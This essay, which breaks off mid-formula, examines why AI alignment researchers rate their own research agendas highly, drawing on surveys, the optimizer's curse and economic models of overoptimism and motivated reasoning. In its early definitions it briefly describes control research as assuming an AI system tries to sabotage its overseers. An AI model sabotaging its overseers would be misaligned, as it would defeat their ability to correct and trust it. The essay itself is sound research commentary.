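# Why alignment researchers rate their own agenda highly: prior belief, motivated reasoning or comparative advantage

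## What a researcher's rating of their own agenda can mean

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, including systems that may become more capable than the people overseeing them. They work on dozens of separate agendas and usually rate their own highly. A researcher may have chosen her agenda because she already believed in it, or come to believe in it because she chose it. She may also be right about the agenda, or at least about where she herself can do the most good. People who hear only her rating cannot easily tell which explanation applies, and some of them are relying on it to decide what to fund or which career to pursue.

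An *agenda* is a line of alignment research with its own problem and methods, and an account of how success would reduce risk. Researchers working on *control* assume that an AI system is trying to sabotage its overseers, and look for ways to get useful work out of it anyway. *Unlearning* aims to delete dangerous knowledge, for instance of virology or hacking, from a trained model. In *debate*, several models criticise each other's arguments and a human judges which argued best.

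Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the third edition of a yearly catalogue, lists many more agendas, often with a "theory of change" attached. Some of these theories rest on large, uncertain assumptions. The one for iterative alignment, which means nudging a model's behaviour through further training, assumes, among other things, that language models do not seem very dangerous and that the relevant capabilities are harder to achieve than alignment. Control is designed for the worst case. Someone who ranks control above iterative alignment is therefore partly expressing a view about what kind of AI is coming.

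Agendas also tend to serve as advice. *Research Agendas*, a topic page on LessWrong, where alignment researchers post much of their work, defines the term to include both what people are working on and what they think would be good for others to work on.

People choosing between agendas mostly can't compare them by their results. A paper can show that a method passes a test today, but whether the method made a catastrophe less likely may stay unclear until far more capable systems exist, or forever, since nobody can observe a catastrophe that was prevented. In free-text answers to a 2024 survey, researchers worried about the lack of objective measures of research impact, according to AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*.

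In the meantime, funders have to award grants and people have to choose careers. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, name uncertainty about which directions reduce risk most as one of the bottlenecks on progress, and warn that without guidance funders and newcomers may drift towards the most visible labs and the prevailing paradigms. They therefore surveyed researchers, and it is hard to see whom else they could have asked. Outsiders may be more neutral, but they know less. Arb Research, for example, warns that its compilers are specialists in almost none of what they cover and spent about two hours on each entry. The people who know an agenda's weaknesses and unpublished results are mostly those working on it.

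The *own-agenda gap* is the difference between the rating a researcher gives their own agenda and the average rating they give other agendas. Someone who gives her own agenda 5 out of 5 and the others 3.5 on average has a gap of 1.5 points. A positive gap doesn't prove bias, because if one agenda really is better than the rest and everybody knows it, the people working on it will show a positive gap just by agreeing with everybody else. It is more suspicious when the researchers on each agenda rate their own highest, because then colleagues with access to much the same evidence disagree according to which agenda they work on.

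### Field ratings and personal ratings

A researcher trained in formal verification (proving mathematically that a program meets its specification) might say that verification is the most promising agenda in alignment. She could mean that the field would reduce risk more by working on verification than by putting the same effort into anything else. This is a *field rating*, a judgment of how much an agenda would reduce risk if the field pursued it, whoever does the work. Or she could mean that she does more good on verification than she would on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), where she would be a beginner. This is a *personal rating*, a judgment of how much good a particular researcher does on the agenda compared with their next best option.

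A researcher's rating of her agenda for the field can differ completely from her rating of it for herself. She might think interpretability matters more to the field and still be right to stay where she is. Ten researchers on ten agendas can all be right that their own is the best for them to work on, though they cannot all be right that it is the best for the field. A student deciding what to learn needs the researcher's field rating and has little use for her personal rating, because the student has different training and alternatives. A phrase like "the most promising agenda" could mean either, and the speaker may not have decided which she means.

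Field ratings are also ambiguous between an agenda's overall importance and the value of giving it more resources, which can differ because a vital agenda may already have all the people it can use. In the notes to its 2026 polls on alignment, CaML, a group that works on building compassion into AI systems, had to explain that one question was about where the next dollar would do the most good, not which area matters more overall.

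### Three explanations

*Self-selection* means that people enter or stay in an agenda because of what they already believe about it or how well they do in it. For example, students who find the case for debate convincing are more likely to apply to a group that works on it. A year later, the group's members will rate debate higher than outsiders do, even if none of them has changed their mind since arriving. Members who lose faith in debate are also more likely to leave, which has the same effect on the group's ratings. The belief comes before the choice and can be reasonable, though people who choose the best-looking of several uncertain options will tend to have overestimated the one they chose.

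*Motivated reasoning* is reasoning shaped by a wish for one conclusion to be true, usually without the reasoner noticing. Here the researcher chooses the agenda before she comes to rate it highly. She may have joined the debate group because it had an opening, or because her supervisor worked there. Years later, her papers, students and reputation all depend on debate being worthwhile, and it would hurt to conclude that it isn't. So she checks papers that criticize debate line by line and accepts supportive ones with little scrutiny. Her rating rises, or stays the same when the evidence should have lowered it.

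*Comparative advantage* is the possibility that the high rating is correct. A person has a comparative advantage in a task when she gives up least elsewhere by doing it, even if she is not the best at it. A researcher with years of experience in verification may well achieve more there than in any other area open to her, and her high personal rating would then be accurate. Comparative advantage explains a high field rating only if she confused the two judgments or took a question about the field to be about herself.

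Self-selection and motivated reasoning can both affect how a researcher rates her own agenda. She may have joined because the arguments convinced her and later, when an experiment went badly, defended the agenda in a way she would not have defended someone else's. Her high rating would then have more than one cause, and it would be more useful to ask how much of her own-agenda gap existed when she joined and how much has developed since.

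### What existing surveys record

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published the survey by O'Brien and colleagues in May 2025. The survey divided technical work on AI reliability and security into 105 sub-areas under 20 headings. This field is wider than alignment and includes, for example, privacy and data-centre security. O'Brien's team chose key papers as examples of each sub-area and invited 515 researchers, starting with those papers' first authors. Fifty-three people, about one in ten, assessed at least one sub-area. Respondents chose the headings that matched their expertise, saw only the sub-areas under those headings, and were encouraged to skip any they didn't know well enough.

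Respondents marked their agreement with two statements about each sub-area on a five-point scale. The *importance* statement was that solving the sub-area's core challenges and putting the solutions into use "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI (more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic impact). The *tractability* statement was that roughly $10 million of extra, targeted investment over two years would bring "significant, measurable advancements". Both statements call for field ratings, since neither mentions the respondent. Comparative advantage alone therefore cannot justify a high mark, although a respondent who pictures her own group spending the $10 million may partly give a personal rating.

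Of the 53 respondents, 52 gave at least one research direction a 4 or better on both statements. IAPS's *Expert Survey*, the institute's summary page, presents this as broad optimism about actionable opportunities, and O'Brien and colleagues call it a strong signal for anyone thinking of funding such work. It looks like a rather weak one. They had invited people largely for having written a leading paper on one of the sub-areas, and then let them choose which headings to rate. Nearly all of them would find something worth funding if the work really is worth funding. They would also do so if they had sorted themselves by prior belief, or if they were protecting an investment. (Nor does anything in the published results establish that the direction a respondent favoured was her own.)

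O'Brien and colleagues recognised that they could not check whether experts favoured their own research areas. They collected responses anonymously, so nobody could match an expert's ratings to the paper that expert had been invited for. The optional background questions were too coarse to help, because they offered fields of expertise as broad as machine learning, and 84% of those who answered chose either that or computer science.

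The ratings probably contain some of the comparisons we would want. Someone who works on debate and picked the heading "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily check) would also have seen four neighbouring techniques. Ten people rated the importance of debate, with an average of 4.1, and ten rated reinforcement learning from AI feedback, under the same heading, with an average of 3.1. We can't tell whether debate researchers produced that difference. Seven people rated the importance of analysing features and circuits inside models, and their ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, which is very large on a five-point scale. Specialists may have disagreed with sceptical researchers in neighbouring areas, but the spread could just as well come from specialists disagreeing among themselves.

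The instruction to rate only one's own areas of expertise was partly meant to make bias more uniform. If specialists always add half a point to their own sub-area and everybody rates everything, sub-areas with more specialists in the sample gain more, which distorts the ranking. If only specialists rate, every sub-area gains the same half point and the order is preserved, but the scores are still inflated. A sub-area that deserves 3.6 gets 4.1, which is above the threshold of 4, and the 52-of-53 result is a count of people who rated something above that threshold. Specialists in different areas may also inflate by different amounts, and with so few raters per sub-area, a single enthusiast can change the ranking. The sub-area that ranked first overall, on forecasting which capabilities emerge as models grow, got its perfect 5 for importance from three people.

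Respondents did not always give high ratings to the areas they chose. The three who rated the importance of optimisation and loss-landscape analysis, a branch of deep-learning theory, gave it an average of 2. This is only weak evidence against the idea that specialists will praise anything close to their own work, because few people study that branch in order to prevent mass casualties, and the three may have chosen the broader heading because of a different sub-area.

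A larger and more recent study has the same weakness. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to judge the severity of AI risks. Each expert rated only risks within their own expertise, and the researchers acknowledge that experts may be especially worried about those risks. They also asked every expert to name the three risks that concerned them most. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth out of 24 on that question, but only twentieth on severity, where the raters had relevant expertise. If specialists always exaggerated the importance of their own subject, we would expect this risk to rank higher on severity. The comparison is loose, though, because severity and personal concern are different measures, and both questions were about risks rather than research agendas.

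Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, report the answers of about 125 alignment researchers, recruited almost entirely through a LessWrong post. AE Studio, which has its own alignment agenda, ran the survey in 2024, and the field has changed a good deal since. One commenter suspected that the post would attract mostly junior and loosely attached people; AE Studio replied that about 80% of respondents had funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. Respondents generally doubted that alignment research was on track to solve the problem before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks), or that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches well. Among broad families of research, they rated evaluations and interpretability highest and theoretical work lowest.

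Doubt of this kind is compatible with an own-agenda gap of any size. The gap is a difference between ratings, so a researcher who gives the other agendas 2 and her own 4 is a pessimist with a large gap. A low opinion of the field can even support a high opinion of one's own agenda. AE Studio itself openly reasons this way. The company favours neglected approaches, most of which it expects would fall into the unpopular theory category. Berg and colleagues take the field's pessimism as further support for these approaches, and suspect that the popular work on evaluations and interpretability is only a local optimum, better than its near neighbours but not the best available. They may be right, but someone already committed to neglected approaches would be likely to reach the same conclusion. Neither write-up of the survey breaks down the ratings by what each respondent worked on, so they don't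 show the respondents' own gaps.

No survey published by early December 2026 appears to record both which agenda each respondent works on and how they rate all the agendas. We therefore don't know how large the own-agenda gap in alignment is or, strictly speaking, whether it exists. Two surveys from 2026 come close to recording both.

CaML compared a panel of 14 researchers with voters on the Effective Altruism Forum. Most of the panel focused on s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. On a scale from −5 to +5, the panel averaged +1.2 and the forum voters −1.2 on the statement that s-risk work is more important at the margin than work on existential risk. We would expect a difference in this direction if researchers rate their own agenda more highly than others do. But CaML chose the panel, the panelists were more divided on this statement than on any other, and 14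 people are too few to provide strong evidence.

The other study, *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), is closer in design. It surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, recorded each one's primary area, and had them all rate the same methods for studying four AI risks. It compared how useful they found research with human subjects, such as testing an intervention on users, and research without them, such as building an automated benchmark. Sociotechnical researchers, who study AI in its social setting and do more human-subject research than technical or governance researchers, favoured human-subject methods by 0.74 points when the harm was serious and current. Among technical researchers, the preference was 0.32 points smaller. So people leaned towards the methods of their own area, although technical researchers still preferred human-subject methods for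 those harms.

However, methods are not agendas, and 77 of the 93 researchers identified with more than one research area, so it is hard to say which area is a researcher's own. Bo and colleagues also interviewed 17 of the researchers. Some had substantive objections to human-subject studies, such as poor controls and badly measured concepts, while technically minded interviewees were often unfamiliar with qualitative work. Either the objections or the unfamiliarity could produce a difference of 0.32 points.

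## Self-selection: researchers choose what they already believe in

Researchers can rate their own agenda above others from their first day at work. If one student joins an interpretability group because she believes in its approach, and a classmate joins an AI control group for the same reason, each will rate her own agenda above the other's. Neither has published anything yet or has much of a reputation to protect, so neither has had much reason to defend her choice.

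The basic argument for self-selection needs very little: people disagree about agendas, and they have some say in which one they join. If a lottery assigned newcomers to groups, their ratings would not line up with their agendas on the first day. When newcomers choose for themselves, the two line up automatically, and the more they disagreed beforehand, the larger the gap. It would be odd to find no gap at all. A researcher who gave several other agendas a higher field rating than her own would have to explain why she wasn't working on one of them. (She might have a good answer, such as being much better at her own.)

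Self-selection as described so far makes researchers' ratings differ without making them wrong. How much newcomers also overestimate the agendas they choose depends on how uncertain they are and whether they account for that uncertainty.

### Choosing the best of ten uncertain options

Suppose a researcher is choosing among ten agendas. The agendas' true values to the field have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds of agendas lie between 40 and 60. She can't see these values, so she estimates them by reading papers and talking to people. Each estimate has an independent random error, which is as likely to be positive as negative and also has a standard deviation of 10. She joins the agenda with the highest estimate.

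Her estimates vary more than the true values because they include the errors, so their standard deviation is √(10² + 10²), or about 14.14. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Her highest estimate therefore averages 50 + 1.54 × 14.14, or about 71.8. But half of the variance in her estimates is error, so on average only half of the 21.8 points above the mean is real. The true value of the agenda she joins averages about 60.9.

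*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. It showed that when decision analysts estimate the value of each option and recommend the highest, the recommended option turns out worse than estimated on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. The effect closely resembles the *winner's curse*. When several firms bid for a contract, each guessing what the work will cost, the lowest bidder probably guessed too low and may well lose money. Andrew Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, agrees that the two have a similar mathematical structure, and the older name, winner's curse, will do for both.

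*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. A researcher picks the agenda she rates highest, so her estimate of it is at least as high as her estimate of the agenda that is really best. Its true value is no higher than that of the best agenda. She therefore overestimates her pick by at least as much as she overestimates the best agenda. Her error about the best agenda averages zero, so her overestimate of her pick averages zero or more.

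The remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the mean before believing it. Here the researcher should keep half of each estimate's distance from 50, because half the variance is error. Her ratings are then accurate on average, and she still has a gap:

| | Chosen agenda | Average of the other nine | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw estimates | 71.8 | 47.6 | 24.2 |
| Shrunk estimates | 60.9 | 48.8 | 12.1 |
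| True values | 60.9 | 48.8 | 12.1 |

Half of the gap in the raw estimates is real, and the winner's curse accounts for the rest. If the researcher made no errors, she would join the best agenda, which would be worth 65.4 on average compared with 48.3 for the others, so her estimates would still have a gap of 17.1. We therefore can't tell from a gap alone whether a researcher has overestimated anything.

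The size of the overestimate depends on how much the options really differ. If all ten agendas were equally good, she would overrate her choice by 15.4 points and nothing real would lie behind her preference. When the true values are far apart, the best option usually wins on merit. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*, give figures for three options. If their true values lie one standard deviation of error apart, the decision-maker picks the best one 73% of the time and overrates her pick by 0.54 standard deviations. If they lie two apart, she is right 92% of the time and overrates it by 0.21. (The original paper had 0.22 and 0.05, because of an error in the simulation, so the curse fades more slowly than its first readers would have thought.)

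Errors that push all of a researcher's estimates in the same direction do less harm. If she is too optimistic about how much money alignment will receive, she may overrate every agenda, but that gives her no reason to favour one over another. Errors that she shares with her colleagues, however, make their agreement weaker evidence than their number suggests. Members of a debate group who all learned the subject from the same few papers, for example, may have made the same mistakes about it.

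Gelman stresses that the curse is expecting too much from a decision, and that the decision may still be good. That holds for the ten agendas, because shrinking all the estimates by the same proportion leaves their order unchanged. But the order can change when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose the researcher scores a well-studied agenda at 75, with the usual error of 10, and a speculative one at 80, with an error of 20. She should keep half of the well-studied agenda's lead over the mean, which brings it to 62.5, but only a fifth of the speculative one's, which brings it to 56. If she trusts the raw scores, she wrongly joins the speculative one. We therefore expect speculative agendas to attract more people who overrate them, even if those agendas are as good on average as the rest.

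Shrinking is harder in practice than in an example. Smith and Winkler describe it as "disciplined skepticism", but it requires a prior distribution for the true values and some idea of how large the errors are, and Ben-Haim asks where these come from. Alignment has no list of finished agendas with known effects on risk from which to estimate them, so a researcher has to guess, and an honest guess can be badly off. If she thinks her errors have a standard deviation of 5 when it is really 10, she will keep four-fifths of her agenda's lead and rate it at 67.4, which is 6.5 points too high. She will have overrated it despite trying to correct for the curse, and without any motivated reasoning.

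### Why colleagues go on disagreeing

Suppose this researcher's colleagues estimate the same ten agendas with independent errors and shrink their estimates properly. A colleague picked at random will rate the researcher's chosen agenda at about 55.4 on average, 5.5 points below the researcher's own rating. In this case the researcher's rating is accurate, and the colleagues rate the agenda too low because they leave out the evidence that someone chose it after looking at all ten. If ten such researchers pooled their estimates, the error on each agenda would fall from 10 points to about 3, and they would all favour the same agenda.

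Alignment researchers talk to each other and seem to know roughly what the others think. Respondents to AE Studio's survey predicted fairly accurately how the field as a whole would rate the main families of research. Yet researchers still work on different things and apparently still disagree. This may be partly because much of what people know about an agenda is hard to convey in conversation. But in a model by the economist Eric Van den Steen, such disagreement would persist even with perfect communication.

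The model in Van den Steen (2004), *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, assumes *differing priors*. A prior is what somebody believes before seeing a given body of evidence. Economists usually assume that everyone has the same prior, so two people who have seen the same evidence must hold the same beliefs. Van den Steen instead allows two people to start from different beliefs even when neither has information that the other lacks. Neither then has a reason to change their mind on hearing the other's opinion. Probability theory has rules for revising a prior but not for choosing one, so one researcher can start out thinking that neural networks probably contain structure that people can learn to read, and another can start out thinking that they probably don't.

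In Van den Steen's model, each agent chooses the action he thinks most likely to succeed, so he is more likely to choose an action whose chances he overestimates than one whose chances he underestimates. Suppose two agendas each have a 50% chance of success, and each researcher's estimate for each agenda is randomly 20 points too high or too low. Three-quarters of researchers will overrate at least one agenda and join one they give a 70% chance. The rest will underrate both and join one they give a 30% chance. On average, researchers will give their own agenda a 60% chance, even though the average estimate for each agenda across all researchers is the correct 50%.

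With ten agendas to choose from, almost everyone finds one to overrate, and the average rises to 70%. Wider disagreement also raises the average. If the errors were 30 points instead of 20, the average for two agendas would be 65%. Van den Steen shows more generally that overoptimism grows with the number of options and with the spread of beliefs about them. Alignment has dozens of agendas and much disagreement, so under this model we would expect a lot of overoptimism.

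The researcher choosing among ten agendas knew that her estimates were noisy, so she had reason to shrink them. Van den Steen's agents have no such reason, because each already holds a considered belief and would have lowered it if it seemed too high. But when a colleague joins an agenda that a researcher considered and rejected, she will think he overestimates its chances, and he will think she overestimates the chances of hers. This is why agents in the model disproportionately expect to do better than others. Van den Steen (2002) adds in an earlier working paper, *Skill or Luck?*, that two people's estimates of their own contributions will often sum to more than 100%.

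The model also applies to how people explain success and failure. Suppose a sound agenda passes an experimental test three times in four, and an unsound one passes it one time in four. A researcher on the agenda thinks it 80% likely to be sound, while an outsider thinks 40%. If the test fails, Bayes' rule implies that the researcher should now think it 57% likely that the agenda is sound and was unlucky, and the outsider 18%. If the test succeeds, the researcher should be 92% confident that the agenda is sound, and the outsider 67%. So the researcher tends to attribute failures to luck and successes to her good choice of agenda. This looks like self-serving bias, but she and the outsider have followed the same rule from different priors.

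"Rational" in Van den Steen's title describes how his agents choose and update their beliefs. The model takes their priors as given. If a student believes in debate because her favourite lecturer did, or because the debate group was the one offering a job, the model treats that belief like any other prior. Someone who suspects bias could therefore accept all of the mathematics and reply that bias shaped the priors. Van den Steen has shown that a gap can arise among people who reason well from their priors, but how much of the gap in alignment arises that way is an empirical question.

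### Judging by a standard one has trained for

Researchers also spend years acquiring skills, and they choose which ones. Santos-Pinto and Sobel (2005), in *A Model of Positive Self-Image in Subjective Assessments*, use this to explain why most people consider themselves better than average at things like driving. Good driving takes several skills, and people disagree about which matter most. Someone who lives in a city values parking and practises it, while someone in a cold climate learns to control a car on ice. When they compare themselves with other drivers, each applies her own standard, and each does well by it because she has practised for it. Neither has to misjudge any particular skill or take pleasure in feeling superior. (The paper's acknowledgements have each author thanking the other for doing 10 percent of the work.)

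We can apply the model to two alignment researchers who each have 100 days to divide between mathematics and experimental work. One thinks mathematics counts for twice as much as experimental skill, and the other thinks the opposite. If the benefit from each skill grows with the square root of the days spent on it, so that returns diminish, each does best by spending 80 days on the skill they favour and 20 on the other. Each researcher is then 25% better than the other by their own standard, and by that standard the other would have needed about 156 days of study to draw level.

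This model describes how people rate their own ability, so it applies most directly to how researchers judge themselves and each other's work. But it also covers the choice of agenda, because Van den Steen's model is a limiting case of it. We get that case if we replace the skills with projects, let the weight on each be its perceived chance of success, and have everyone put all their effort into one. A researcher's standard can also affect her field ratings. Someone who thinks alignment is mainly a mathematical problem will see theorems as progress and may see a hundred experiments as a distraction.

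The effect is stronger when people have more freedom to decide what a trait means. Santos-Pinto and Sobel cite an experiment by Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg, who gave some people a list of two, four or six attributes from which to define a trait and gave others no list. The more restricted the choice, the less people rated themselves above the median. If the same holds for researchers, the effect should be strong in alignment, which has no agreed measure of progress. Santos-Pinto and Sobel's model also implies that people who share a standard will rank each other's skills in the same way. Debate researchers might then rate themselves above interpretability researchers but be quite realistic about their standing among other debate researchers.

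Santos-Pinto and Sobel acknowledge that most of these results would also follow if people instead adjusted their standard to suit the skills they already had. In a study they discuss, Dunning, Perie and Story asked people which attributes were the best examples of intelligence, and a week later asked how well those attributes described them. The two sets of answers were positively correlated, but the correlation doesn't show whether people had acquired the skills they valued or come to value the skills they had.

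One way to separate the two is to look at traits that nobody can practise. If tall basketball players think height matters more to the game than short players do, they can't have grown tall because they valued height. Santos-Pinto and Sobel knew of no study comparing fixed and changeable traits in this way. In alignment, the closest equivalent may be a degree finished before the person had heard of the field. If mathematics graduates favoured mathematical agendas, the skill would have come before the belief. But the graduates might also be better at seeing what mathematics can do.

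### Selection by staying

Researchers also leave agendas, and those who leave are not a random sample. John Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, describes two new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows, including things its overseers can't observe. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she has made no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate. He gets some small but tangible results and feels he is making progress, so he continues and funders keep paying him.

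How much Bob's work helps humanity survive is very hard to measure, but anyone can see that he has produced something. Over many Alices and Bobs, Wentworth argues, the field fills up with people who work on whatever yields visible output, whether or not it matters. He thinks that Bob has in fact made no progress on any problem that is likely to be decisive. But the selection model doesn't depend on this, and he says explicitly that under it the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. (He has a separate model in which newcomers flinch away from hard problems and rationalise afterwards, which is a form of motivated reasoning.)

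Wentworth's selection, which sorts people by what they manage to produce rather than by what they believe when they join, can also raise an agenda's ratings. Suppose a hundred people join an agenda and rate it 3.5 out of 5 on average. A year later, the half with a result to show have raised their average rating to 4, and the half without one have lowered theirs to 3. If the second half leave, a survey of the agenda's researchers will find an average of 4, even though the average across the original hundred is still 3.5. So if senior researchers rate their agenda higher than newcomers do, that alone doesn't show that years of commitment have distorted their judgment. Testing that would require following the same people over time, including those who left.

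Leaving an agenda also affects what people later learn about it. *Rational learning and information sampling*, which builds on a 2005 model by Denrell, proves that judgments can be biased even when people process their information perfectly and know how they came by it. The bias comes from which information they collect. A researcher whose first project on debate fails through bad luck may reasonably leave, and then sees little further evidence that could correct her low opinion. One who stays after a lucky success gets more evidence, some of it disappointing. On this account, part of the own-agenda gap could come from outsiders rating the agenda too low, so outsiders may not be neutral judges.

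Wentworth also applies selection to companies. He imagines the head of an AI lab who needs a safety strategy and consults two prominent thinkers. One says that alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing to build advanced AI. The other's views can be stretched to accommodate a race, so the lab adopts them. It might then hire researchers who share those views, and they would sincerely rate the lab's agenda highly, even though the lab chose it because it was convenient. Researchers can thus select themselves into an agenda that someone else chose for worse reasons.

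There is some evidence that tangible output matters. AE Studio suspects that researchers favour evaluations and interpretability because progress there is more direct, measurable and prestigious in the short term, which would fit Wentworth's model. But its survey ratings didn't establish the reason, and the company prefers neglected approaches. Tractability is also a good reason to work on something. One LessWrong reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* argued that much of what Wentworth criticises is correct prioritisation by tractability. If visible results are even a rough sign of useful work, then selection by staying moves people towards agendas where they do some good, and the high ratings from those who stay are partly deserved.

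The same reviewer thought most of the post came down to taste, with a person who likes physics-style approaches complaining that the average researcher doesn't. Wentworth says the field needs people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc, and that his own studies gave him something close to that background. Santos-Pinto and Sobel would expect this view from someone who had built the skills he thought mattered. He may still be right, and the same suspicion applies to his critics, but his low opinion of other researchers' agendas isn't a neutral baseline for judging their own opinions of those agendas.

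### Whether selection can explain resistance to bad news

The main objection to self-selection is that it explains why a researcher rates her agenda highly, but not why she keeps doing so when the results are poor. The winner's curse strengthens this objection. If newcomers don't shrink their estimates to correct for it, they will on average have joined agendas that are worse than they thought, and their ratings should drift down as evidence comes in, in the example from 71.8 towards 60.9. If they do shrink them, their ratings should on average stay where they are. A typical researcher's rating of her own agenda shouldn't rise after she joins in either case. A rating that stays high through several years of disappointing experiments therefore looks like evidence of something besides selection.

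Defenders of the selection explanation can reply that differing priors also slow down learning. In the earlier test, which a sound agenda passes three times in four and an unsound one passes one time in four, a failure divides the odds that the agenda is sound by three, whatever someone believed beforehand. The researcher who started at 80% falls to 57%, a noticeable drop. But the people most likely to have joined are the most confident ones, and a researcher who started at 99% falls only to 97%. She would need five failures in a row to drop below 50%. If each experiment takes a year, she could look immovable for most of a doctorate while updating correctly.

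Researchers may also disagree about how much weight a test deserves. *Overconfidence by Bayesian-Rational Agents* (Van den Steen, 2011) shows that people who try to weigh evidence optimally give too much weight to sources whose precision they overestimate and too little to those whose precision they underestimate. This makes them overconfident in their conclusions, and the overconfidence tends to grow as they get more data. A researcher who trusts her group's own benchmark and doubts an outside replication can become more certain after seeing mixed results. Van den Steen's 2002 paper likewise concludes that the biases in his model hinder learning.

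The reply is good as far as it goes, but a prior of 99% is strange for an agenda in a young field. The more extreme the priors someone has to assume, the less the explanation differs from saying that the researcher is stubborn. Differing priors also can't excuse every kind of resistance. A researcher who always thought a test was uninformative can consistently dismiss a failure, but she should be equally unimpressed by a success. If she called the test decisive when she expected her method to pass, and calls it badly designed now that the method has failed, her prior about the agenda can't justify the change. She would need to have learned something about the test itself, beyond the fact that her method failed it.

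## Motivated reasoning: belief protects a choice already made

Motivated reasoning can explain why a researcher calls a test decisive, then calls it badly designed after her method fails it. She might have judged the same test fairly if a rival agenda had failed it.

Motivated reasoning can produce a large error without anyone being dishonest. *The motivated reasoning critique of effective altruism* (Zhang, 2021) quotes a consultant who published a cost-effectiveness analysis of a new medical device while working for the start-up developing it. The company never pressed for a particular answer, but it paid well and offered trips to nice places. About ten years later, the consultant reread the article and saw that nearly every assumption slightly favoured the device. The peer reviewers had noticed nothing because each estimate was reasonable by itself, and the consultant had felt objective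 throughout.

The case for an alignment agenda usually contains many such estimates. Suppose an agenda reduces risk only if six things go right, and the evidence supports giving each a 70% chance. The agenda then has a 12% chance of working. Giving each step 77% would not seem unreasonable, but a researcher who does so will put the agenda's chance at 21%.

### What a researcher stands to lose

Suppose a researcher has worked on debate for six years and begins to suspect it will never reduce risk much. If she is right, she has spent those years badly, and the papers that made her name matter less than she has told everyone. She also has a grant to renew, and her closest colleagues, some of them friends, work on debate too. She probably went into alignment to help prevent a catastrophe, so she would have to accept that she hasn't been helping.

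These stakes can affect which evidence she looks for. Seth Herd, who studied cognitive bias in intelligence analysts before moving to alignment, writes in *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* that the mind predicts a line of thought will be unpleasant and turns away before consciously confronting it. So the researcher may spend years measuring whether debate beats a baseline without asking whether any lab would use it. Her grant gives her a reason to prefer experiments that will yield something for the next report, and her colleagues mostly send her papers that favour debate. Herd cites a meta-analysis by Hart and colleagues in which people chose material supporting their view almost twice as often as material opposing it.

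Her standard of proof can shift too. One good result is enough for a talk, but she will want several replications before withdrawing a published claim, because that is embarrassing. After six years she also knows enough to find a flaw in almost any experiment, and she is likely to look harder for one when a bad result would invalidate more of her work. Herd describes a study in which Taber and Lodge asked people to set their feelings aside and judge political arguments. Those with the strongest beliefs and the most knowledge spent 25–50% longer on arguments they disagreed with. On average, they reported more than six hostile thoughts about each of these arguments and about half a thought on how to make it stronger. Herd says expertise doesn't usually reduce the bias, because it helps people justify their conclusions as well as correct them.

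The evidence on memory is weaker. In the studies Herd looked at, people sometimes remembered agreeable arguments about 10% better than disagreeable ones, but sometimes equally well or worse. Those studies mostly prompted people to recall arguments they had recently read. The debate researcher, however, rehearses the case for debate every time she applies for money, and retells its successes to new students. This repetition alone may make the arguments against debate come to mind less easily. Herd also suspects that people remember the most irritating objections to their views instead of the best ones.

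Most of these experiments used students or paid online volunteers, often on political questions, and they don't show how large the effects are among alignment researchers. It is also hard to separate motives from priors in these experiments. Herd reports a proof by Little that if a study doesn't measure people's prior beliefs and has only a proxy for their motives, such as party membership, unmotivated people with different priors could have produced the same results. A few studies avoid this problem. Celniker and Ditto measured prior beliefs directly and still found that what people wanted to be true separately affected how they rated a study's methods. Herd concludes that a good fraction of the bias is probably motivated, but that the direct evidence is limited.

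### Cognitive dissonance and sunk cost

*Cognitive dissonance* is the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash with each other or with one's own behaviour. The debate researcher thinks of herself as a sensible person who wants to reduce risk, and she has given six years to something that may not reduce it. Since she can't undo those years, one way to resolve the conflict is to rate debate more highly. In 1982 the economists Akerlof and Dickens built a model on this idea, in which a worker takes a job in a dangerous industry and then comes to underestimate the danger because fear is unpleasant. The worker may go without safety equipment as a result.

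A *sunk cost* is time, money or reputation already spent, which nobody can recover and which should therefore not affect the next choice. Suppose the researcher could spend the next three years on debate, with a 10% chance of a useful result, or on interpretability, with a 20% chance of an equally useful one. The last six years are gone whichever she picks, so they give her no reason to prefer debate. People often carry on anyway because stopping would feel like waste. (Her skills and contacts are a different matter. She can still use them, and they may be a good reason to stay, but they should already be part of the 10%.)

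Sunk costs and dissonance can operate separately. A sunk cost affects whether a researcher continues with an agenda, even if she believes nothing false about it. She might tell her friends that she has lost faith in debate and still finish her book on it because she has written half. She would show no own-agenda gap in a survey. Dissonance affects the belief itself, and can do so before she has done much work on the agenda. Someone who turned down an interpretability job last week to work on debate already has a choice to justify.

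Sunk costs and dissonance should also affect different people. The pull of sunk costs should grow with the years spent on an agenda, whoever chose it. Dissonance should be strongest in people who chose their agenda freely, and weaker in a student whose supervisor assigned the topic. But sunk costs can also lead to dissonance. A researcher who stays for a seventh year because of the first six has made another choice that she will want to think well of.

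### Weighing a pleasant belief against the evidence

Evidence limits what people can believe. Caplin and Leahy (2019), in *Wishful Thinking*, model someone who enjoys expecting good outcomes but finds a belief harder to sustain the more plainly the evidence contradicts it. They don't assume that anyone consciously weighs the pleasure against the difficulty.

Suppose the evidence gives an agenda a probability *p* of mattering, and the researcher chooses to believe *q*. The model measures the distance between the two with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

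D = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

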